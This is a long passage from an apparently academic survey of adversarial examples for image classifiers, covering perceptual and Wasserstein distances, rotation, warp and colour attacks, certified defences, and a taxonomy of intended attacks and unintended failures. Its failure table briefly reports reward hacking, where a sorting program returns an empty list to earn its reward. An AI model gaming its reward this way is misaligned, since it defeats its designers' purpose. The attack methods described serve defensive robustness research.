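Noise can also produce a larger distance than a change of digit. *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a set of slides by Goodfellow (2018), includes an MNIST 7 and 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L2. Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.3 leaves it readable but gives an L2 distance of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. L-infinity works better here, because the 7 and the 9 are 0.996 apart in that norm, while the noisy copy is only 0.3 from the original. This is a reason to prefer L-infinity when giving a digit's label to nearby images, although the stripes show that it is a poor measure of similarity when the contents of an image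 move.

Some changes are obvious but don't alter an image's correct label. Peng and colleagues adjusted the brightness of MNIST digits by applying the same curve to every pixel, so pixels of equal brightness stayed equal. The backgrounds turned grey and the strokes changed shade, but people could still read the digits. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell to 9.79%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

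### Learned perceptual distance

SSIM, a better formula for comparing pixels, solves only part of the problem. It gives the horse and its slightly moved copy a similarity of 0.36 out of 1. Sharif and colleagues also found photographs of two different animals that score 0.89.

If a distance always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, anyone with one labelled example of each class could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, so practical substitutes can only approximate it.

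One substitute compares what a neural network computes from the two images. LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, passes both through a trained image classifier and records the outputs of each layer. At each position in a layer, it scales the outputs to have length 1. It then divides each layer by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate, and joins everything into one long list φ(x). The distance is

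d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

LPIPS is still a Euclidean distance, but between the network's features instead of between pixels. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) used it to define a perturbation set containing every image x′ whose distance d(x, x′) from the original image x is at most ε. Their main attack maximises the classifier's loss minus a penalty that applies only when d exceeds ε. In a study of seven kinds of attack, they found that LPIPS matched people's judgements of how visible the changes were.

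They also trained networks against this attack and tested them on a 100-class subset of ImageNet under five attacks not used in their training: L2, L-infinity, warping, recolouring and changes made through JPEG compression. Union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all five attacks, was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for a network trained against L2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained against L-infinity attacks. The perceptually trained network still misclassified about two-thirds of the images under at least one attack. The distance itself also depends on a neural network, which may have weaknesses of its own.

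### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance deals more directly with movement. It treats brightness as a pile of sand and measures the least work needed to rearrange one image into the other:

W(x, x′) = the minimum of the sum over i and j of πᵢⱼcᵢⱼ,

where πᵢⱼ is the amount of brightness moved from pixel i to pixel j, and cᵢⱼ is the distance between those pixels. The plan must use up all the brightness in the first image and produce exactly the second. If the total brightness of the striped image is scaled to 1, shifting the stripes by one pixel gives a distance of 1, because all the brightness moves one pixel.

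If a black greyscale image has a single white dot, moving the dot one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, and moving it five pixels gives 5. The L2 distance is √2 both times, because one pixel turns black and another turns white however far apart they are. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reports that the Wasserstein distance also grew roughly in proportion to the size of common real-world changes to images, but the L2 distance did not.

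In its basic form, the measure requires both images to have the same total brightness. Comparing an image with a brighter copy therefore means rescaling both first, which hides the difference between them. Moving a little ink a short way can also turn one digit into another, even though the measured distance is small.

The Wasserstein distance is also harder to use in an attack, because PGD's projection step, which is simple for L-infinity, becomes an optimisation problem in itself. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) solves this problem approximately by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table of possible movements. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) checked the results with an exact solver and found that the adversarial images were much closer to the originals than the budget required. The attack was therefore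 weaker than it should have been, and tests that relied on it could overstate robustness.

### Unrestricted examples judged by people

Another approach is to use people's judgments instead of a distance. "Unrestricted" has two meanings here. Laidlaw and colleagues use it for any image that a classifier and people label differently, however odd the image looks. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition: the change to the pixels has no norm limit, the classifier gets the image wrong, and people still give the original label and don't notice that the image has been altered.

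To test the last condition, they had 346 people rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Each person saw 50 real photographs and 50 images from one of six attacks. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models. An attack passes if its average rating is within 0.2 of the average for real photographs.

The researchers used an equivalence test, which assumes at the start that the averages differ by more than 0.2 and requires evidence against that assumption. Failing to find a difference would not be enough to pass, because a small study might miss a real one.

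All six attacks failed the test. The least noticeable, AdvPP, averaged −0.52, while the real photographs shown with it averaged 0.59, a gap more than five times the tolerance. Natural Color Fool, which recolours parts of a picture, had the widest gap, 2.72, but it fooled the classifier on 92% of images, compared with 8% for AdvPP. The classifier had been trained against L-infinity attacks, so the six attacks may have needed larger changes than they would against an ordinary network. Raters were looking for signs of editing, so the study measures whether people notice a change, not whether they would mislabel the image.

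Automatic scores were poor substitutes for human raters. A combined ranking from eight image-quality measures put Natural Color Fool first, although people found it the most obvious. Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 measures that compare an altered image with its original, and even the best rarely correlated above 0.3 with people's ratings. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, flagged 95% of the Natural Color Fool images but only 29% of the AdvPP images. Screening an attack with GPT-4o costs about $5, compared with £215 for a study with people, but the model is least reliable on the subtlest changes.

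### Do real attackers need invisible changes?

All these measures try to capture what people would notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, question whether that matters for security. They describe five levels of freedom that an attacker may have, from least to most:

| Type of input | What the attacker may do | Example |
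|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change a given input in ways people cannot detect | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Change a given input in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Supply anything that looks real | Wearing a disguise past face recognition and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Supply anything that carries the required content | Spam or working malware |
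| Unconstrained input | Supply anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Viewers of a pirated boxing match don't mind a cropped picture or a strange border, so the pirate has no reason to hide the changes. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack may go undetected for longer, but an attacker who can't make a subtle change can usually make an obvious one. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down without knowing any machine learning.

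They also tried obvious changes on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. Altering only background pixels, well away from the digit's strokes, reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle caused an error after a median of six tries and required no access to the network's parameters.

The simplest attack is to submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Robust training can make this easier, because it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

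### The case for keeping norm bounds

Defenders of norm bounds can accept most of these objections. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in their 2014 paper, intended norm-bounded examples as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. Despite their counterexamples, Jacobsen and colleagues still call norm robustness "a useful benchmark task". With a set norm and budget, every research group can run the same test without relabeling the images.

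Norm robustness can be necessary but not sufficient for withstanding an attacker who may make any change that preserves an image's content. Such an attacker may make tiny changes, so a classifier that fails on those fails against this attacker too. A classifier that withstands them may still fail on a shifted or recoloured image. This reasoning holds only if every image within the budget keeps its label. That is true for a change of one brightness level in a photograph, but not for an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST, where some images within the budget show a different digit.

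There is less support for the hope that solutions would carry over. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had seen little sign that they did, and the 0.5% union accuracy that Laidlaw and colleagues measured for L-infinity training supports them. L-infinity training alone did make the billion-parameter ImageNet network of Wang and colleagues more robust to L1 and L2 attacks, but that result only shows robustness carrying over from one norm to others.

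Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the 2018 critique, disagrees with his co-authors about how much accuracy on ordinary images a defence may give up. They argue that a higher error rate on these images should count as a loss of security. He replies that errors matter more if attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models, even if such errors are a tiny share of all possible images. The right balance then depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison that the paper cites, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers using the tested method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

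## Rotations, shifts, warps and changes of viewpoint

Geometric transformations form a separate category because the attacker chooses a few numbers, called parameters, and the limits apply to those parameters. In a ten-degree rotation, for example, the angle alone determines how all 3,072 values of a small colour image change. The resulting pixel differences can be very large, as with the stripes that moved by one pixel, without making the picture any harder to recognise.

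### Rotations and shifts

Put the centre of the image at (0, 0). Rotating the image by an angle r and then shifting it by (a, b) moves whatever was at (u, v) to

u′ = u cos r − v sin r + a

v′ = u sin r + v cos r + b.

With r = 30° and a shift of (3, 0), a detail at (10, 0) moves to about (11.7, 5). Pixels sit at whole-number positions, so software must calculate the values in between. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, averages the four nearest pixels, giving more weight to the closer ones. Software usually fills the empty corners with black.

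If T(x; a, b, r) is the transformed image, the perturbation set for shifts of up to 3 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees is

S(x) = { T(x; a, b, r) : |a| ≤ 3, |b| ≤ 3, |r| ≤ 30° }.

This set has three dimensions, while a norm ball around the same image has 3,072. It is also curved. Averaging a photograph with its tilted copy gives a double exposure, which no rotation can produce. In an L1, L2 or L-infinity ball, the average of two images is always in the ball. The exact formulas for the shortest path to a straight boundary therefore don't apply to this set.

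Engstrom, Tran and colleagues used these limits on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017, conference version 2019). On ImageNet they allowed shifts of up to 24 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. Their strongest attack tried every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 in all. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every combination. They also tried a single random transformation, the worst of ten random ones, and 200 steps of projected gradient descent on the two shifts and the angle. The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks with standard training.

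| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random transformation | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of ten random transformations | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| All 775 combinations | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

Even a single random transformation reduces the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by just over a third. This matters even without an attacker, because cameras and objects are often slightly off-centre or tilted.

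Combining rotations with shifts makes the attack much stronger. On MNIST, accuracy was 89.8% under shifts alone and 71.0% under rotations alone, so the model classified at least 60% of the digits correctly under both when the attacks were applied separately. Accuracy fell to 26% under the combinations, so at least a third of the digits were misclassified only when rotation and shift were combined.

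Rotating or shifting a picture can cut off its edges, which could explain some of the errors. To check, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and trained new networks on the bordered images. The grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

### Why ten random tries beat gradient search

Gradient search is the standard tool for norm-bounded attacks, but for rotations and shifts it did no better on CIFAR-10 than a single random choice of angle and shift. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss as the angle and shift varied and found many separate peaks, most of them low, so a gradient search gets stuck on the nearest one. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives little direction.

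Mądry and colleagues found that the local maxima of the loss within an L-infinity budget had nearly equal values, so it hardly mattered which one PGD reached. It matters a great deal for rotations and shifts, and Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the small number of parameters makes the problem worse. The angles that fool a network are scattered, so it may misclassify a picture at 8 degrees, classify it correctly at 12 and misclassify it again at 20.

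Random guessing is limited as an attack because the errors cluster on certain images. On CIFAR-10, 20% of images survived ten independent random transformations, whereas only 0.7% would have if every image had the same 61% chance of surviving each one. Most images have only a few transformations that fool the network, but a sizeable minority are misclassified under a fifth or more of the transformations in the grid.

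The random and grid attacks are practical because they need only the network's outputs, so an attacker without access to the parameters can run the full grid search with 775 queries per image. The same test would work on a vision transformer or a vision-language model, but the results above come from convolutional networks of the late 2010s and are not error rates for current systems.

### What different kinds of training gained

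Training against L-infinity noise gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts. Under the grid search on CIFAR-10, a network trained this way had 6.0% accuracy, compared with 2.8% for the standard network. On MNIST, it did much worse than the standard network, with 1.2% accuracy compared with 26%. Moving a sharp edge can change a pixel's value by nearly 1, so most rotated and shifted images lie far outside the set that the training covers.

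Engstrom and colleagues compared several other training methods. Standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet already includes random crops, which amount to small shifts, so they also trained networks without the crops.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random crops | 90.3 | 1.9 | 70.8 | 16.5 |
| Standard | 92.6 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
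| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 32.9 |
| Worst of ten random transformations | 91.3 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 52.8 |

Training on randomly transformed images, a form of data augmentation, helped greatly on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it raised accuracy against the grid search by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by ten. Worst-of-ten training did better. Each time it uses an image, it draws ten transformations and trains on the one with the highest loss. This is adversarial training with a crude search for the inner maximum, and it takes about six times as long as standard training.

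The researchers also had the network classify several randomly transformed copies of each input and return the most common answer. Combining this vote with worst-of-ten training raised accuracy under the grid search to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Voting alone is not a reliable defence, since it lowered the standard MNIST network's accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%.

An attacker can also rotate or shift an image and then add L-infinity noise. Engstrom and colleagues found that the accuracy losses from the two attacks roughly add up. If rotation alone lowered a network's accuracy by 20 points and noise alone lowered it by 30, the combination would lower it by about 50. A network's accuracy against either attack alone is therefore not a reliable measure of its accuracy against the combination.

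### Smooth warps

An attacker can move each part of an image slightly differently, rather than moving the whole image by one rule. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu et al., 2018) describes such an attack. For each pixel of the new image, the attacker chooses a displacement (Δu, Δv) to a location in the original, and bilinear interpolation at that location gives the pixel's value. The displacements together are called a flow field. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 pixels, so its flow field has 2,048 parameters.

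With complete freedom, the attacker could scramble the picture, so the attack penalises neighbouring pixels for moving differently. It solves

minimise f(x′) + τF, where

F = the sum over neighbouring pixels p and q of √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² ).

Here f is the Carlini–Wagner logit loss with κ = 0, and the constant τ was 0.05 in the main experiments. F measures distortion rather than distance moved, so shifting the entire picture five pixels to the left adds nothing to F, because all the displacements are equal. A rotation by 30 degrees adds about 0.52 for every pair of neighbouring pixels.

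Every step of this process is differentiable, so the attacker can use the gradient of the loss to adjust the flow field. The search avoids the trouble that Engstrom and colleagues had with three parameters, perhaps because thousands of displacements give it many more ways to escape a poor local maximum. The attack produced the chosen wrong class in more than 99.9% of attempts against three MNIST networks and about 99% against two CIFAR-10 networks. Most of the movement was along the edges of objects. In an ImageNet photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the movement was on the bike.

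The warps are hard to see. Xiao and colleagues showed 93 people an original photograph and its warped copy side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the warped copy 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart.

Adversarial training against L-infinity noise gave only partial protection against warping. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained with PGD withstood the fast gradient sign method on 77% of attempts but the warping attack on only 51%. The comparison somewhat favours the warp, because the noise could change each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels, while the warp's distortion was penalised but not capped.

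Blurring the warped images with a three-by-three average restored the right answer for 59% to 80% of the MNIST examples and about half of the CIFAR-10 ones. When the attacker included the blur in the calculation, the attack's success rate went back to nearly 100%.

Later attacks kept the flow field but applied it differently. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) looks for a single flow field that works on many images, and *SSTA* (2023) combines the warp with a mask that selects the region to change.

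### Measuring the smallest transformation

Engstrom and colleagues searched for transformations within set limits. An attack can also search for the smallest transformation that changes the model's answer, as minimum-norm attacks do for pixel changes. This requires a way to compare the sizes of different transformations, such as a rotation of 5 degrees, a shift of two pixels and an enlargement of 10%.

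*Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) measures how much an image changes as it is gradually transformed. A path from the original image to the transformed one is a series of closely spaced intermediate images, each a transformed version of the original. Its length is the sum of the L2 distances between successive images, with the steps made as small as possible. The distance between the original and the transformed image is the length of the shortest such path, divided by the original's L2 norm so that results for different images can be compared.

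Unlike plain L2, this measure grows as the white dot moves farther across a black background. Each pixel of movement adds √2, so moving five pixels gives a distance of about 7.1.

Manitest searches a grid of possible transformations, moving outwards from the original image in order of distance until the predicted label changes. The average of this distance over many images is the classifier's invariance score, and higher is better. On MNIST, a convolutional network and a classifier built on fixed mathematical filters had almost the same test error, 0.7% and 0.8%, but their invariance scores for shifts were 1.7 and 2.1. For CIFAR-10 images with average scores or lower, Fawzi and Frossard could hardly tell the original from the version produced by the smallest transformation that fooled the network.

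The grid of transformations grows very quickly as parameters are added. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) introduces ManiFool, which uses gradients instead. At each step, ManiFool finds the pixel change that would most reduce the current class's lead, then applies the combination of rotation, shift and scaling that comes closest to producing that change. It repeats this until the network's predicted class changes.

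| Transformations allowed on MNIST | ManiFool score | Manitest score | ManiFool time | Manitest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Shifts and rotations | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6 s | 23.9 s |
| Shifts, rotations and scaling | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1 s | 29.5 s |

On MNIST, ManiFool overestimated the smallest distance by at most 9%. Engstrom and colleagues doubt that a gradient method can reliably come this close, because they found many low peaks. The MNIST comparison only partly addresses this doubt, since MNIST is where their own gradient search did best relative to random guessing. Kanbak and colleagues had no exact search to check against for ImageNet.

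On ImageNet, deeper networks of the same design were more invariant, but the 18-layer ResNet scored below the 16-layer VGG. One extra pass through the training data with ManiFool's transformed images raised a CIFAR-10 network's score for affine transformations, which include rotation, scaling, shifting and slanting, from 1.13 to 1.78. An extra pass with random transformations of similar size raised it to 1.55, and one with ordinary images gave 1.10.

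### Changes of viewpoint

A photograph of a bus shows only the sides that faced the camera. Rotating or warping the photograph rearranges the pixels already in it, but walking around the bus brings its hidden sides into view. No flow field can reveal those sides, so the perturbation set for a change of viewpoint depends on the three-dimensional object as well as the image. An attacker needs either the object itself or a digital model of it and a renderer, the software that turns the model into a picture.

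A solid object's pose has six parameters, three for position and three for orientation. If the renderer is differentiable, an attacker can backpropagate the loss through the pixels to the pose and follow the gradient. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) uses this kind of attack to study how networks misclassify familiar objects in strange poses. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the attack's threat model as one in which the attacker knows the network's parameters and may choose any pose, however large the change.

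If the pose is unrestricted, the correct label can again be unclear. A stop sign seen exactly from the side is a thin line that nobody could read, so a network's failure to recognise it is little evidence of a weakness. Failure on an overturned bus is more informative, because a person would recognise the bus even though few training photographs show one. The textbook places such cases on the boundary between adversarial robustness and the ability to handle inputs unlike the training data.

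In the attacks so far, the attacker chooses the transformation. Someone who puts a sticker on a real stop sign has the opposite problem, because the approaching car determines the distance and angle of view. A perturbation that works from one exact position may fail a metre further on. The attacker therefore designs it for many views at once:

minimise over δ the average over t of L(θ, t(x + δ), y*).

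Each t is a change in viewing conditions, such as rotation, size or lighting, and y* is the wrong class the attacker wants. At each step, the attacker draws several transformations at random, computes the gradient for each and moves δ along their average. A pattern that works from 70% of positions therefore scores higher than one that works perfectly but only from straight ahead. Athalye and colleagues used this approach, known as expectation over transformation, in 2018, and Kotyan cites their work as showing that adversarial three-dimensional objects are possible.

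In this formula, the perturbation δ causes the error, and the transformations are obstacles for the attacker. A sticker designed this way changes part of the sign's surface whether or not the car moves, so using rotations in its design does not make it a geometric attack.

### Colour changes, where nothing moves

Kotyan also lists a "color-channel permutation" under geometric transformations and cites Kantipudi, Dubey and Chakraborty (2020), in *Color Channel Perturbation Attacks for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*. A permutation would swap the channels, for example by using the red values as green ones. Kantipudi and colleagues do something more general and mix them:

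new red = s(α₁ × red + α₂ × green + α₃ × blue)/3 + b.

New green and new blue have the same form, each with its own three weights. The nine weights are random numbers between 0 and 1 and are the same for every pixel in an image. The constants s and b keep the image at a reasonable brightness.

A red pixel of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) becomes (0.20, 0.51, 0.31), a dull green, when s = 2 and b = 0, the values for CIFAR-10, and the weights are (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) for new red, (0.9, 0.3, 0.1) for new green and (0.4, 0.6, 0.8) for new blue. White letters stay almost white, so a driver could still read the word on the sign.

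Recolouring each image with fresh random weights reduced the accuracy of a DenseNet, a common convolutional network, from 92.7% to 56.5% on CIFAR-10. A VGG network's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 75.9%. These are averages over random draws, so an attacker who picked the worst weights for each image would lower accuracy further. When the whole test set was recoloured with the same weights, the DenseNet's accuracy ranged from 38% to 78% over thirty draws. Adding recoloured images to the training data raised its accuracy on recoloured test images to 88.7% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones to 90.6%.

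Colour mixing has a good deal in common with rotation. Both apply one rule to the whole image and have only a few parameters, and both can change pixel values far beyond the usual norm budgets while leaving an object recognisable. An attacker can try either at random without knowing the network, and augmentation helps against both. The difference is in what the rule acts on:

- Rotation: new image at position p = old image at some other position.
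- Colour mixing: new image at position p = a mixture of the old colours at p.

If a geometric transformation changes where content appears, as the name implies, then colour mixing is not one, because it leaves every edge and corner in place. Kotyan's entry makes sense only if the category covers any change that a few shared parameters can describe. That broader category would also include the brightness curves that Peng and colleagues applied to MNIST digits.

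Some attacks combine spatial distortion with changes to pixel values. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) uses a flow field to shift colour information and mentions an earlier attack that distorts both positions and pixel values.

Changing the colours in an image can also change its correct label. A red car turned green is still a car, but a red traffic light turned green should be labelled differently. Rotation can also change the label, as when a 6 becomes a 9, so the allowed range of colour changes and rotations has to depend on the task.

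### Certificates for geometric changes

Shifts by whole numbers of pixels, up to 3 in each direction, produce only 49 images from one input, so a network that classifies all of them correctly is certain to withstand this attack on that input. A grid search over rotations or fractional shifts can't give the same proof, because a harmful value may lie between two grid points. A proof for these transformations must also cover the values between grid points.

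Norm certificates can cover the gaps between sampled angles. In a 32-by-32 image with bilinear interpolation, rotating the picture by a further 0.058 degrees changes no value by more than 8/255. A network with an L-infinity certificate of 8/255 at each of about 520 evenly spaced angles is therefore covered for every rotation of up to 30 degrees. Adding shifts of up to 3 pixels in both directions raises the number of grid points needed to more than 100 million. Tighter bounds can reduce this number, but it still rises steeply with each new parameter.

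Randomised smoothing can also work on the angle instead of the pixels. The classifier turns the input by many random angles, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and returns the commonest answer. An attacker who rotates the input by r only moves the centre of that distribution. By the same argument as for L2 noise, the answer stays the same as long as

|r| < σΦ⁻¹(p),

where p is the share of random rotations that give this answer. With σ = 20° and p = 0.95, the certificate covers rotations of up to about 33 degrees.

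This argument assumes that rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives exactly the same result as rotating it by 30. This is not true on a pixel grid, because each interpolation blurs the image slightly and each rotation may cut off corners. A valid proof must also bound this difference, for example by treating it as a small L2 perturbation and adding ordinary pixel noise to cover it. The voting method of Engstrom and colleagues resembles angle smoothing but has no proof, so its 56% on ImageNet is robust accuracy, not certified accuracy.

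### Does spatial robustness conflict with norm robustness?

Engstrom and colleagues call the two kinds of robustness "largely orthogonal", meaning that gaining one neither brings nor prevents the other. In *You can't have it all*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) argue that improving one makes the other worse.

In their experiments, training networks on random rotations or shifts over wider ranges made their predictions change less often on transformed images but more often under PGD. Training with larger L-infinity budgets made networks more robust to PGD, but their predictions became less stable under random rotations and shifts. The pattern held on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet, and also for networks with quarter-turn rotations built into their architecture.

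These results concern random transformations, including rotations of up to 180 degrees, and mostly measure whether an answer changes rather than whether it is correct. The evidence is mixed within the narrower range that Engstrom and colleagues used. Under one random transformation, their CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity perturbations kept 73% of its ordinary accuracy, while the standard network kept 66%. On MNIST, the L-infinity-trained network kept 89% and the standard network 95%.

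Kamath and colleagues also prove that the trade-off is inevitable in a simple model. As in Tramèr and Boneh's example, each input has one strong value, which equals the label with probability p, and many faint ones. Here the faint values follow a fixed pattern, and the label sets its sign. A spatial transformation rearranges the faint values but leaves the strong value in place, just as rotating an image leaves its central pixel in place. In this model, if a classifier's accuracy stays near 100% under every small L-infinity attack, and p is close to one half, then random transformations that include a half turn reduce its accuracy to about 50%.

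No such classifier exists, however. The L-infinity attacker in this model can make the faint values of one class look exactly like those of the other, so a classifier's accuracies with and without the attack add up to at most 2p. Its robust accuracy therefore can't exceed p, which is about as good as guessing when p is near one half. With p = 0.95, a classifier that reads only the strong value is right 95% of the time under both the L-infinity attacks and the transformations, and no classifier has higher robust accuracy. So the model doesn't show that a robust classifier must handle rotations badly. The case for a trade-off depends on the experiments, which show only what current training methods achieve.

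Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, prove that, with unlimited data, the classifier that is best against the worst transformation is also best on ordinary images. The proof assumes that each image belongs to one family of transformed versions, that families never overlap, and that all members of a family have the same label. A classifier can then give one answer for the whole family without making extra mistakes. The argument doesn't apply to L-infinity balls, because they overlap and a chain of small pixel changes can lead from any picture to any other.

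The proof doesn't cover norm robustness, so it doesn't contradict the experiments of Kamath and colleagues. It also depends on where each family ends. Enough small rotations turn a 6 into a 9, so the assumption holds only if the data contain no continuous series of rotated digits between the two.

Yang and colleagues turned the idea into a training method that penalises a network for giving different outputs on an image and its worst transformed version. On CIFAR-10, this cut errors under the worst transformation by about 20% relative to earlier augmentation methods, with no extra computation. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers that already vary in tilt, robust training also improved accuracy on unaltered test images.

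## Intended attacks and unintended failures

A road sign rotated by a vandal can look the same as one rotated by a lorry reversing into its post. Intent has its own category in the classic taxonomy because it concerns how a failure came about. The category goes back to Siva Kumar and colleagues, who divided the failures of machine-learning systems into intentional and unintentional ones in 2019. In an intentional failure, an active adversary tries to subvert the system, whether to get a wrong classification, learn private training data or copy the model. In an unintentional failure, the system produces an outcome that is "formally correct but completely unsafe".

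### Eleven attacks and six failures

Two of the eleven intentional failures involve adversarial examples. Perturbation attacks alter an input file, and physical attacks use objects such as patterned glasses that defeat face recognition. Reprogramming also uses crafted inputs, but it makes the network do a different job, such as making a photograph classifier count squares. Four attacks extract information about the model or its training data. The remaining four are poisoning, backdoors, tampering with models that others download, and exploiting ordinary software bugs.

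The six unintentional failures are more varied. The reward-hacking example below comes from Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A system earns its reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose | A program rewarded for sorting a list returns an empty list, which has nothing out of order |
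| Side effects | A system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal | A robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase on the way |
| Distributional shift | A system can't cope with conditions that differ from those it learned in | Agents trained to avoid lava in a simulation fail after testers move the lava slightly |
| Natural adversarial examples | A system gets an unaltered input wrong | A network labels a clear photograph of a squirrel "sea lion" |
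| Common corruption | Ordinary degradation of the input causes errors | Fog, noise or a change of contrast lowers accuracy |
| Incomplete testing | Developers don't test the conditions the system will meet | They test subtle pixel changes but not a stop sign that the wind has knocked down |

The phrase "formally correct but completely unsafe" fits the empty list and the broken vase well, where the system did what it was rewarded for. It doesn't fit the squirrel, because "sea lion" is wrong. Read literally, the two definitions leave out ordinary misclassifications that nobody tried to cause, but the second list includes several. The lists make more sense if the only test is whether someone was trying to make the system fail.

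The six entries also overlap, so the catalogue works better as a checklist than as a set of separate categories. For example, a car driving in fog for the first time is exposed to both a common corruption and a distributional shift, and its developers may also have tested it incompletely.

Siva Kumar and colleagues record different information about attacks and unintentional failures. For each attack, they note whether it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three standard concerns of computer security, and usually how much the attacker must know. All six unintentional failures have the same entry, "safety of the system". This suits the catalogue, which was partly meant to help security staff fit machine learning into their existing procedures. Microsoft used it to change its development process so that engineers can consult a threat model before they deploy a system.

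### Can an attack be unintended?

Kotyan uses the same distinction but calls both categories attacks. In an "intended attack", the adversary maliciously intends to make the model misclassify. In an "unintended attack", the model misclassifies because of unintended failures in training or inference. Kotyan gives reward hacking as an example.

The phrase "unintended attack" can make sense, even though an attack normally needs someone to carry it out. Perturbations made to fool one network often fool others too, so someone who deliberately attacks one company's classifier may unintentionally disrupt another company's without knowing that it exists. A shopkeeper who hangs a patterned banner beside a road sign for some other purpose may also cause an error.

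Neither case matches Kotyan's description, which includes no attacker and no deliberate act. "Unintended failure", the older term, is clearer. Calling intended attacks "malicious" is also a problem, because a developer who runs PGD against the company's own network wants to cause errors but not harm. If intended attacks require malice and unintended ones require an accident, this test fits neither group, although researchers produce most published adversarial examples this way.

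### Two definitions applied to identical images

The dispute over intent also affects the definition of an adversarial example. Writers use one of two tests:

- By design: someone made or chose the input in order to cause an error.
- By effect: the input is an altered version of another, and the model gets it wrong although the right answer has not changed.

Siva Kumar et al. use a strict intent-based definition, in which the input comes "from a malicious entity" whose sole aim is to mislead the system. Carlini et al. and Serban et al. also require intent, though not malice. Kotyan's formula and the glossary of Vassilev et al. use only the effect. The glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified testing sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. This definition doesn't specify who modified the sample or why, even though the rest of their taxonomy covers only attacks.

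Suppose an attacker adds faint noise to a stop-sign image, and a car's classifier labels it "speed limit". By coincidence, a faulty sensor in another car with the same classifier produces an image with exactly the same 3,072 pixel values. The classifier is a fixed function, so it mislabels both images in the same way.

| Input | Adversarial by design? | Adversarial by effect? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's image | Yes | Yes |
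| The identical image from the faulty sensor | No | Yes |
| An attacker's image that fails to fool the classifier | Yes, if an attempt is enough | No |
| An untouched photograph that the classifier gets wrong | Only if someone chose it for that reason | No |

As the first two rows show, whether an image is adversarial by design depends on its history. A detector that examines only the pixels could not distinguish these two cases. It would need other evidence, such as a log of thousands of nearly identical queries from one account.

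Accidental pixel noise is almost impossible to match to an attacker's chosen perturbation. With a budget of 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 values can take up to 17 brightness levels, so the perturbation set contains up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, images. An attacker who tilts a sign, however, chooses only an angle and a small shift, and a badly mounted camera can easily produce nearly the same view by accident.

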